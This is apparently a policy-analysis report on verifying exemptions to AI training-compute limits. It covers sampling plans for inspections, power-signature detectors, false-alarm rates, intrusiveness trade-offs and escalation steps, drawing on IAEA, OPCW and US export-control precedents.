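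Declared facilities accept continuous checks on how they use all their chips. Inspectors can use cameras, measure power and network traffic, require the operator to declare its workloads, and rerun some of those workloads. If inspectors cannot get enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off under supervision. An inspector who saw a laboratory do a hundred seven-hour training runs in a row would have good reason to ask which model each run started from. Inspectors would have a firmer basis for stopping such a series if a clause applied the thresholds to the total training compute of a model and the earlier models it was built from.

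### Reviewing code and methods

The draft would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much cheaper to train or much more capable. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. Size limits do little to enforce this ban because experiments on methods can be small. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's 2025 finding that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s to develop, or around 10²¹ FLOP.

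Scher lists 28 ways to check a ban on research, and some would suit a narrower research exemption. He considers reviewing the code for training on monitored chips one of the most valuable. A group might discover a forbidden method on a few hidden chips, but it would want a large, monitored cluster to make full use of it. Reviewers could catch the method there, unless the group also did the large run on hidden chips.

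An AI system could review the code and report only whether it had found a prohibited method, so inspectors would not see the rest of the code. The verifier would still have to make sure that the system reviewed the code the chips actually ran, and that nobody had tricked the system.

Laboratories could also register their plans in advance, as medical researchers register clinical trials. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental violations and to leave deliberate violators with fewer excuses. A signed ledger of code changes would let inspectors review earlier work. Inspectors could also test the finished models. If a model declared at 10²³ FLOP performs like others trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the declaration may omit a teacher model or a chain of earlier training runs. Scher warns that test results can only justify further investigation, because nobody can yet reliably predict a model's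 abilities from its training inputs.

### What researchers would lose

Most academic projects would probably fall below 10²² FLOP and need no approval under the draft. For larger projects, the burden could be considerable. A doctoral student might wait weeks for two foreign inspectors, then find on the second day that the experiment needs a different setting. The draft lets the technical body approve a set of small changes in advance to address this, but researchers often don't know which changes they will need. Keeping the records may be less of a burden. *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems* argues that searchable records of past runs would help teams avoid wasting computing time repeating experiments.

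Unpublished ideas are harder to protect. The draft gives inspectors supervised access, requires a log of what they open, and forbids them to take data or storage devices away. But an inspector can remember a new training method, which can be a few lines of code. The technical body also passes information about declared runs to the American and Chinese governments. A laboratory that competes with groups in either country would find automated review easier to accept. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such checks to suppress legitimate research.

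### Why a fixed ceiling loosens every year

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, so a fixed ceiling permits more capable models each year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold.

The more recent *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates to get a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. The main estimate measures the computing needed to run a model at a fixed test score, and the other three concern training, so the result is only a rough guide to training ceilings. The table shows how much computing at today's efficiency would be needed to match a later run of 10²⁴ FLOP if each rate continued.

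| Yearly gain | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| 7.5 times | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 4.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁸ |

Algorithmic progress may loosen low compute ceilings more slowly than high ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from such progress depend heavily on scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 20, or about 1.3 a year, compared with an earlier overall estimate of 22,000, or about 2.7 a year. But 10¹⁶ FLOP is a million times smaller than the draft's lowest threshold, so a research ceiling probably benefits little.

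A regulator can keep lowering the ceiling, and Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 2.5 each year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 10²² within five years to keep the ability it permits constant. Many ordinary academic projects would then need approval. The number of chips that can safely go unmonitored shrinks as well. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 16 H100s would become fewer than two in two years. Progress can also come in jumps that a scheduled review would miss. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

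This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the size of training runs. An exemption for AI research allows research on algorithms, since some of the laboratories it covers will be working on the improvements that make its ceiling too high.

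## How many checks are needed, and how often

A verifier can't examine everything that exempt chips do, so it has to check a sample and estimate what the sample is likely to miss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, faced the same problem and left the details to an advisory group. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the group identified four quantities to set: how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they may raise a false alarm. For AI chips, the first could be a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The other three largely determine how many checks the verifier has to make.

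### Sampling sites

Suppose a fraction *f* of a very large group is involved in diversion, and the verifier makes *n* random draws. Each draw misses the diversion with probability 1 − *f*. If the draws are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the detection probability is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

When there are few sites, the draws cannot be treated as independent, because an inspector does not visit the same site twice. Let *N* be the number of sites, *D* the number of diverters, and *n* the number of visits. The first visit misses with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it does, *N* − 1 sites remain, including all *D* diverters, so the second visit misses with probability (*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1), and so on. The product of these *n* fractions is the chance of missing every diverter, and 1 minus that product is the detection probability.

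Suppose 2 of 200 exempt sites are diverting. The inspectors miss both only if they visit neither. After 137 visits, 63 sites are left, and the chance that both diverters are among them is 63/200 × 62/199, or 9.8 per cent. The chance of detecting at least one is therefore just over 90 per cent. The formula for independent draws would give 230 visits for the same probability, which is more than the number of sites.

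The table shows how many visits are needed for detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, which the IAEA calls low, medium and high verification levels.

| Diverters among 200 sites | Visits for 20% | Visits for 50% | Visits for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 41 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 21 |

Checking a sample of sites works well for detecting widespread cheating but poorly when only one or two sites cheat. Under a rule on large training runs, one cheating site may be enough to cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

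### Sampling records instead

Detection is easier when the verifier samples records of what the chips did. If 1 per cent of the records show diverted work, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. This holds whether the archive contains a hundred thousand records or a hundred million. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes such spot checks for customers who rent AI computing, gives a similar example in which a provider has tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation, and checking 10 blocks finds the tampering about 65 per cent of the time.

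Suppose each record at the hypothetical site with 10,000 chips covers one chip for one hour. The forbidden run then accounts for 8 per cent of the year's records. A random sample of 40 records would have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one from the run.

Checking 40 records also takes much less labour than visiting 137 sites. Software can draw the records and rerun the work without anyone travelling, and can repeat the check the following week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that physical inspections are already possible but take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

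The 96 per cent figure depends on the archive being complete. If the operator leaves out the records from the training run, *f* falls to zero and the verifier cannot detect the run with a sample of any size. Before sampling, the verifier therefore has to check that every chip-hour has a record, including idle hours. The operator must also have handed over hashes of the records beforehand, as in Cankaya's design.

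The check must also recognise diverted work in the records it examines. If it does so with probability *q*, the detection probability falls to 1 − (1 − *fq*)ⁿ. Against the best disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, their classifier had a *q* of 43 per cent. At that rate, checking 300 records would give a 73 per cent chance of detection instead of 95, and the verifier would need about 700 records to get back to 95. These figures assume that the chance of recognising diverted work is independent from one record to the next. If a disguise works every time, *q* is zero and checking more records does not help.

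A check can also be broken without anyone noticing. In one of Kimpson's experiments, the recordings used to fit the detector left out idle chips, but the recordings used to set its alarm threshold included them. This pushed the threshold so high that the detector missed all 188 bursts of hidden training. It also raised no false alarms, which might have revealed the fault. Kimpson exposed the fault by running the detector on known training work. The faulty version flagged 0.17 per cent of this work, and the properly fitted one flagged all of it.

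A verifier could estimate *q* by secretly adding examples of known training to the records. If the check catches 29 independent test cases in a row, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that *q* is at least 90 per cent for training of that kind, though a cheat may use a different kind.

Shavit calculates that a verifier using his scheme of logged weight fingerprints must inspect 771 chips a year, if the operator owns 100,000, to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within a month. For a pool of 10 million chips, the number rises to 77,200, because the same run uses a share of the pool a hundred times smaller. If those 10 million chips were faster, roughly a future world stock, he calculates that the verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

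### How quickly a run can finish

How often to check depends on how long the forbidden work takes. A run of *F* operations on *C* chips, each performing *u* useful operations a second, takes *F*/(*C* × *u*) seconds. The table assumes that *u* is 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for an H100. The first row has 758 chips, the smallest number above the US threshold for remote access.

| H100s in use | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
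|---|---|---|---|
| 758 | 38 days | 382 days | 10 years |
| 4,000 | 7 days | 72 days | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These times could be overestimates. If the chips use 8-bit numbers at half of their peak speed, as the MIRI draft treaty assumes, 10,000 of them reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days. A cautious verifier would plan for the shorter time. However, very large groups of chips usually lose some time to communication and breakdowns.

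A cheat could use fewer chips for longer, hoping that an inspector is less likely to pick one of them. Shavit finds that making a run ten times as long lowers the probability of detection by less than 5 per cent, because the run also goes through ten times as many rounds of sampling.

### The longest useful gap between checks

Suppose a check can detect training only while it is happening, and the verifier wants to stop the run before it finishes. In the worst case, the run begins just after a check, so the next check must leave enough time to analyse the result and stop the chips. If the run takes *T* days and this response takes *R* days, checks can be at most *T* − *R* days apart.

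A run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes 29 days (*T*). If the response takes a week, the checks can be at most 22 days apart. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP on the same chips takes 3 days, which is shorter than the response, so no schedule of visits is frequent enough. The verifier would need either continuous monitoring with a much faster response or hardware that cannot do the work.

Even if inspectors can stop the run on the day they arrive, a yearly visit is frequent enough only if the run takes more than a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes that long only at a site with fewer than about 790 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP only at a site with fewer than about 7,900.

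An inspector who comes once a year on a random day has an 8 per cent chance of arriving during a 29-day run. For a 90 per cent chance, the site would need 28 random visits a year. Thirteen evenly spaced visits would always catch the run in progress, unless the operator noticed the pattern and paused the run before each one.

This limit is looser for records than for live measurements. The IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event from how often inspectors look and how long the evidence lasts. A live measurement has to happen during the run, but inspectors can check records for as long as the operator has to keep them. A yearly inspection of 13 months of complete records can therefore cover the whole year.

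A yearly check may still come too late to prevent anything. When the inspector reaches the hypothetical site in December, the operator has had about three months to copy the finished model elsewhere. Yearly checks of records make sense if the threat of punishment deters operators, but they are not enough if the finished model is itself the danger.

Checking small batches of records remotely every two weeks would be much better. The July run is 8 per cent of the site's work for the year, but 40 per cent while it is under way. Six random records from any full fortnight of the run would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from it. An operator could instead spread the run evenly over the year, so that it makes up 8 per cent of every fortnight's work. Checking 40 random records a fortnight would still have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one from the run in the first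 two weeks, and would require just over 1,000 records a year for the site.

Nuclear inspectors also base their timetable on how fast a cheat could make weapon parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's 2001 glossary set the standard goals for detecting a sudden diversion at one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or conversion in a reactor. Even the one-month goal is longer than the 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, so the IAEA accepted that it might detect the fastest diversions too late to stop them. For AI chips, the timetable would depend on the size of the site instead of the type of material.

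### False alarms

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest work, 10,000 checks of honest work produce about 100 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. For this reason, the IAEA normally keeps its own false-alarm probability low, such as 1 per cent.

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 checks concern real diversion and that the test catches 90 per cent of it. The verifier then has 9 real alarms among about 109. It could run a second test on everything that the first one flagged. If the second test has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first test's, the picture changes completely:

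| | False alarms | Real diversions flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| Both tests | 1 | 8 | 89% |

The price is one more missed diversion, since requiring both tests to agree lowers detection from 90 to 81 per cent.

Independent checks are hard to get. Kimpson's monitor scores a five-second window of current every second and raises an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows look wrong. This filters out isolated errors, but neighbouring windows share four seconds of the same recording, so they are far from independent. Two power sensors may also give the same wrong result if a scientific simulation draws power in the same rhythm as training. Rerunning the recorded work is a better second test because it uses a different kind of evidence.

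The number of false alarms from a detector that monitors a whole building depends on how long it observes. The detector in Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, as chips alternate between computing and exchanging gradients. In simulations, it finds at least 96 per cent of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1 per cent of windows. A day has 288 such windows, so an honest site would set off about three false alarms a day, and 200 honest sites nearly 600.

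They also test a full day of observation, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. Running one such test a day at each of 200 sites would produce about 73 false alarms a year, which a small team could investigate. The strongest disguise they found hides training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute windows, but the day-long test still catches at least 87 per cent of the runs that use it. If detection in each window were independent, almost no runs would escape. Some presumably do partly because a run that hides well in one window tends to hide well all day.

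This disguise also slows training, because it varies the amount of work in each training step. In small experiments, the operator needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to get an equally good model. At that rate, a 29-day run would take between 56 and 106 days, giving the verifier more chances to catch it. But the power traces came from a mathematical model rather than a real data centre, so the error rates may differ in practice.

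### Random or risk-based selection

Suppose the verifier can make 40 visits a year to the 200 sites. It rates 40 of the sites as high-risk, perhaps because they are large, have fast links between chips or have recently changed owners. If there is only one diverter, the verifier thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its site is among these 40. The table shows the chance of visiting the diverter's site under three plans.

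| How the verifier uses its 40 visits | If its risk rating is right | If the cheat deliberately uses a low-risk site |
|---|---|---|
| At random among all 200 sites | 20% | 20% |
| One to each high-risk site | 70% | 0% |
| 20 at random in each group | 39% | 13% |

Choosing sites by risk works best if the verifier knows what cheaters look like and the cheaters don't know what the verifier is looking for. They will probably find out, because operators can tell each other who gets inspected. A mixed plan gives up some detection at high-risk sites so that no site is completely safe for cheating. If the verifier has good reason to trust its risk ratings, it could divide the visits differently, for example 30 by risk and 10 at random.

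Random visits also show how common diversion is, though it takes many visits to show much. If 12 of the 200 sites were diverting, 40 random visits would still miss all 12 about 6 per cent of the time, so a year in which no visit finds diversion is weak evidence that no site is diverting.

The IAEA analyses the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material and concentrates its effort on the more important ones, but it also inspects at random, sometimes without notice. A risk-based plan has to follow an actual assessment of risk, but the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in its May audit that none of BIS's specialists carried out risk assessments when choosing which shipments to check, and that they kept no records of the analysis behind their choices.

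### Where the formulas fail

Random checks drawn from a list of declared chips cannot select undeclared ones, however large the sample. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a site's power draw with what its declared chips should need. If 10,000 H100s should draw about 13 megawatts and the site draws 18, the extra 5 megawatts could supply about 3,800 more chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest checking data centres for hidden rooms, and looking for secret sites through the suppliers of their specialised equipment.

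**Warning before an inspection.** The formulas assume that a cheating operator does not know when a check is coming. An operator with 48 hours' notice can pause the run until the inspectors leave, so a four-day visit delays it by only six days. Operators could also bring in chips from another site to pass a count. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" and counters it at nuclear fuel factories with random inspections at short notice. The factory sends details of its operations to a secure electronic mailbox in near real time, before it knows whether an inspector will come. A data centre could send hashes of its workload records in the same way.

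Suppose a government spreads the forbidden run over 200 sites with 10,000 chips each to hide it. Each site contributes about 35,000 chip-hours, which is the work of four chips for a year, or 0.04 per cent of the site's annual capacity. Ordinary training would be very slow across so many sites, but generating rollouts would not. If inspectors visit ten sites and check 40 records at each, they have a 15 per cent chance of picking at least one record from the run. If they check 40 records at all 200 sites, they have a 96 per cent chance. But a verifier that tolerates 1 per cent of unexplained chip-hours at every site would let through enough computing for 25 such runs.

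A cheat can also divide the diversion between different kinds of site. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) works through a made-up but realistic uranium plant with separate stores of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. Taking everything from the enriched store would mean tampering with at least two cylinders. The cheat's best plan is to take about a fifth of what it needs from the depleted store and the rest from a single enriched cylinder, which it almost empties. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8 per cent chance of picking that one. Checks on the depleted store raise the overall chance of catching the cheat to 11.2 per cent.

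The equivalent for AI chips would be a run split across an inference site, a university and a recommender system's cluster. A verifier will overestimate its chance of catching such a run if it plans its checks for each exemption separately, as if the whole run took place under that exemption.

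## How intrusive the checks must be, and what to do with a doubtful result

Every sampling plan in the previous section depends on the operator letting the verifier see information such as a job record, a power reading or a customer's question. Honest operators have good reasons to refuse some of these requests, and a cheating operator can give the same reasons.

### What each measure exposes

The table ranks six measures by how much harm a leak would do, from least to most. The order is a judgement and depends on the site. A laboratory with no outside customers, for instance, has no customer list to protect.

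| Measure | Secret at risk | Who would see it | Protection available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration of the site, its chips and their planned use | How fast a company is growing; for a state, where to aim an attack | Officials | Confidential filing; ranges instead of exact figures |
| Power and traffic totals | When large jobs start and stop | A monitoring device, and analysts after an alarm | The device sends out only alarms |
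| Customer list | Who buys how much, including military users | Officials, auditors, sometimes the chip seller | An independent auditor reads the list on site |
| Site visit | Security weaknesses in the layout, guards, cooling and cables | Inspectors in person | Managed access along an agreed route |
| Captured traffic | Users' questions and personal data | Computers in an isolated facility, ideally no person | Only hashes and a brief result leave the building |
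| Code and weights | The product itself and unpublished training methods | Reviewing software, or inspectors under supervision | Fingerprints, logged access, no copies |

A measure that collects more information can leak less of it. In Cankaya's design, taps copy every customer's questions, but the copies stay in the building. A customer list is much shorter, but more people may read it, because the US remote-access rule requires a chip seller to obtain the data centre's customer checks and be able to pass them to BIS.

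An operator might offer hashes of its customers' names instead of the names. This would protect very little, because a verifier can hash every name in a company register and look for matches. If a name were missing from the register, the verifier would have nothing to investigate.

Some protections also make a check less useful. Reporting only a daily power total keeps competitors from learning when a company begins a large training run, but it also hides the second-by-second pattern that the detectors look for. Keeping the detector in a sealed box on site avoids this problem if both sides trust the box.

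Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by whose permission the verifier needs. Five, including satellite images, customs data and whistleblowers, don't require the suspected country's permission. These methods can still be intrusive, since an engineer who reports a forbidden run may also reveal how the company trains its models. For inspections that do need permission, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out a forbidden run but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing.

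### A university, a company and a rival state

Suppose a university department has three servers with eight H100s each, exempt for research runs of up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Even doing 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, the 24 chips would need about 16 months to reach that limit. The verifier mainly needs to know that there are still 24 chips and that they are not working with chips elsewhere. A declaration, a signed list of serial numbers every few months and an occasional random visit should be enough. Reading the department's code would expose unpublished research and add little to the verifier's confidence.

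The MIRI draft treaty would be stricter, because 24 H100s exceed its limit for unmonitored chips and could reach its threshold for prior approval in five days.

Verifying the hypothetical 10,000-chip inference site would take more than a chip count and a customer list. The operator could accept slow links between small groups of chips, which inspectors can check without seeing any customer data. Or it could keep its fast links and let the verifier record the outside traffic and rerun a sample. A company that runs one chatbot for one bank might prefer slow links, while a cloud provider whose customers change their software every week might need fast ones. Slow links do not stop rollouts, so a verifier worried about those would need some recorded traffic even if the operator accepted slow links. An outside auditor could check the customers. No inspector would have to read the weights, because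 a fingerprint can show whether they have changed.

The third site has 100,000 chips and belongs to a rival state. It could finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so even weekly visits would be too infrequent. The verifier would not trust the chips' own signatures, and the state would not trust the verifier's instruments. This site would need taps on the links inside and outside the building, an isolated facility with computers from both sides, and inspectors present at all times. Wasil and colleagues cite the START I nuclear weapons treaty as a precedent, because it provided for continuous monitoring of specific facilities.

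If the site also does military work, the state has secrets it will not show any inspector. The state could move its military computing to a separate site that has no exemption and is subject to the ordinary limit. Harack and colleagues include keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites among their best practices for verification. If the state will neither separate the work nor allow the checks, the verifier can refuse the exemption. It is reasonable to expect the operator to provide the evidence, since it is asking for special treatment.

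### Many small exemptions

These choices are based on the assumption that checks should become more intrusive as the exempted computing power grows. Twenty-four H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak would take 33 years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, while 10,000 would take 29 days. But a leak can hurt a small laboratory as much as a large company. Intrusive checks therefore sacrifice about as much secrecy at small sites as at large ones, while preventing much less misuse.

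The main objection is that small exemptions add up. Four hundred departments with 24 chips each have 9,600 in total, which could finish the same run in 30 days if they worked together efficiently. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training over many sites with little loss. On that assumption, verification has to cover small data centres too.

Scher and colleagues deal with this partly through their definition of a cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work on the same job. The 16-chip limit also applies to the chips' total memory, to make distributed training harder.

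A verifier could combine the two positions by basing the intrusiveness of its checks on how many chips one owner, user or government controls in total, instead of on how many are in each building. Every exempt site would file a declaration. If one ministry controlled all 400 departments' chips, the verifier would treat them as a single site with 9,600 chips. This would fail if the departments hid who was really using their chips, so the verifier should also pick a few departments at random for a closer check. Traffic totals might reveal an exchange of large weight updates, but universities also move large datasets for ordinary reasons, and rollouts sent as text would hardly show up.

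### Espionage, back doors and self-reports

Operators fear that a device installed to check on them could also spy on them or control their chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, and cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied the allegation, and in August its chief security officer wrote that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and should not have them, because hackers could exploit them. The location software Nvidia described that December is consistent with this position, since operators can choose not to install it.

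Researchers who favour verification accept that it has risks. Harack and colleagues describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which being open enough to prove compliance is thought to make a state less secure. They consider this the central political problem for some agreements. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their treaty.

Scher and colleagues do not think that states can rely on each other's reports. If monitoring were voluntary, some states would refuse, and China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. Voluntary software updates would not solve the problem either, because an owner could choose not to install them.

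Syria's chemical weapons show that even thorough checks of declared facilities can miss what a government with a strong motive to lie has left out. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. In May 2026, inspectors were still finding undeclared weapons, including dozens of aerial bombs and rockets, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

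Self-reports still have some value because they commit the operator to a specific claim. If an operator declares that 10,000 chips are doing only inference, a power reading or a former employee can contradict that claim. Without the declaration, the operator could give a new explanation for each piece of evidence.

The fear of hidden control is most convincing when the manufacturer can remotely operate a function inside the chip. It is much less convincing for a current probe around a power cable, which cannot send the chip commands. Taps cannot send commands either, but they copy secrets, so the risk of espionage remains. The two sides could reduce that risk by building and inspecting the devices together. Until they have such devices, a state that refuses intrusive checks may be hiding a violation or may just be cautious.

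### When US officials cannot complete a check

If an export control officer cannot complete a check, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS can also do this when it has too little evidence to put a buyer on the Entity List, whose members face stricter licence requirements.

Exporters cannot ship to a company on the Unverified List under a *licence exception*, which is a standing permission to ship without an individual licence. A shipment that needs no licence even without an exception can go ahead once the company has given the exporter a written statement. A listed company that runs a recommender system could therefore apparently still order more chips, because BIS leaves recommenders out of the remote-access licence requirement altogether.

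Under a BIS policy memorandum of October 2022, BIS is supposed to put a company on the Unverified List if the host government's inaction has blocked a check for 60 days. If the government keeps refusing to cooperate, a further 60-day process can move the company to the Entity List. The hypothetical training run takes 72 days, so an operator whose government stalled for the full 120 days could finish it almost seven weeks before being moved to the Entity List.

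### Clarification and challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a more formal procedure for doubts. Under its *Article IX*, a state that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states. The other state has ten days to answer. If the answer is inadequate, the Council can ask for further explanation and have a group of experts examine the available information. If the doubt remains 60 days after the request to the Council, the state that raised it can request a special session of all member states.

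A member can also demand a *challenge inspection* of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its point of entry. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote to do so within 12 hours of receiving the request. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The inspected state must give access, subject to the rules on managed access.

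No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, more than 28 years after the Convention came into force, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have asked for other kinds of mission instead, for example in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In a compliance report, the U.S. government (2019) describes diplomatic outreach as the first step and a challenge inspection as an escalation.

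The accuser also takes risks. It has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which may have come from spies, and a clean result would help the accused. If the Council finds that the accuser abused its right to demand an inspection, it considers whether the accuser should pay some of the costs. The same risks would probably discourage states from demanding inspections of data centres.

A procedure that nobody uses may also not be ready when someone needs it. In May 2025, 51 states had still not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter the country, and 107 had no radio frequencies on record for inspectors to use.

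The OPCW's staff cannot step in when states hesitate. After allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan, the Director-General told the Council that his staff had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a situation (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). A verifier for AI chips would need that authority, at least to inspect exempt sites, where the operator could agree to inspections in advance.

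The MIRI draft treaty also includes challenge inspections, but its own Executive Council has to approve them. That council would start with two members, the United States and China, and could act only by consensus. If this rule applies to inspections, either country could veto one on its own territory. The Convention's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, would be much safer.

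### The unexplained chemical at Barzah

In November 2018, OPCW inspectors found a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a Damascus site belonging to Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre. Al-Bab's *Outstanding issues fuel suspicion Syria hiding chemical weapons* (2020) identifies it as ethyl ethylphosphonate. According to the laboratory reports, it "could be the primary hydrolysis product" of a Schedule 1 chemical, the residue left when water breaks that chemical down. The result was suspicious, but it did not prove that anyone had made a weapon there.

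The Syrian authorities said they would look into it. Nearly three years later, they still had not given enough information for the OPCW to close the matter, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2021). In the same month as that report, Syria refused a visa to one expert from the separate team examining its declaration. The OPCW cancelled the team's trip because it did not accept that Syria could choose the team's experts.

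By then, the other members had punished Syria, but for much more than the Barzah sample. In July 2020 the Council gave it 90 days to declare any remaining weapons and the facilities behind three chemical attacks in 2017, and to resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the members suspended several of its rights.

Inspectors got much better access after the Syrian government fell in December 2024. In spring 2025 they visited important facilities of the same research centre, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria's chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). In May 2026, 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised about Syria's declaration since 2014 were still open.

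### From a doubtful record to a shutdown

Suppose the verifier at the hypothetical site reruns 40 records in July and one does not match. If harmless faults spoil 1 per cent of records, an honest site would have at least one mismatch in about a third of such samples. The verifier should therefore ask for an explanation before penalising the operator. It should also order the operator to keep all its logs, saved models and hardware.

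The order to keep evidence has to be enforceable. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a Syrian military base and advised the authorities to keep them there, but they were gone when inspectors arrived in January 2026. The authorities said the cylinders had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed by a scrapyard. An operator can delete a model much faster than cylinders can be removed and destroyed, so the verifier should already hold hashes of the records and know from earlier inventories which chips should be there.

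The next step is for the verifier to extend the sample by rerunning 300 records from the same fortnight. It should find about 3 mismatches at an honest site, and about 120 if 4,000 of the 10,000 chips are training and none of their records match. The OPCW also takes more samples when a result needs clarifying. In August 2025 it found traces of a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels in Syria, and four more samples the following January indicated a second agent. Those results took until May, whereas a data centre's isolated facility could probably rerun 300 records within a day.

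If the larger sample also looks suspicious, inspectors should arrive at short notice. Twelve hours' notice gives the operator enough time to stop a program and delete files, but not to replace 4,000 chips unnoticed. The inspectors would compare the hardware with the inventory, look for unrecorded cables and interview the engineers separately.

If the operator still cannot explain the records, or refuses entry, the verifier should suspend the exemption. The suspension could cover only the 4,000 unexplained chips, so the other 6,000 can keep serving customers, some of which may be hospitals. The operator would then have to get a licence for the suspended chips or stop using them. Wasil and colleagues suggest that small-scale chip smuggling deserves a milder response than a forbidden training run.

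Powering the chips down is the last step. Inspectors should first take fingerprints of the weights in the chips' fast memory, because that memory loses its contents when the power goes off. A meter can then confirm that the chips are off, and seals can keep them off.

The table gives an example deadline for each step, counted from the first doubtful result. The last two columns show how much of a 10²⁵ FLOP run the chips could complete by that deadline.

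| Step | Deadline | 4,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator explains the mismatch | Day 2 | 3% | 69% |
| The verifier reruns a larger sample | Day 3 | 4% | Finished |
| Inspectors arrive | Day 5 | 7% | Finished |
| The verifier suspends the exemption | Day 7 | 10% | Finished |
| The operator powers the chips down | Day 8 | 11% | Finished |

If the run on 4,000 chips began just after a fortnightly check, it would be 19 per cent complete when the next check gave the first doubtful result. The verifier would still have time to stop it. The ten days the Convention allows for an answer equal another 14 per cent of the run's length, and the 60 days before a special session equal 83 per cent.

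At a site with 100,000 chips, the verifier has to restrict the site before investigating a doubtful result. If the alarm were false, slowing the links between groups of chips would do less damage than a shutdown, because most customers would still get their answers. The operator would have to install the switches for slowing the links before it receives the exemption.

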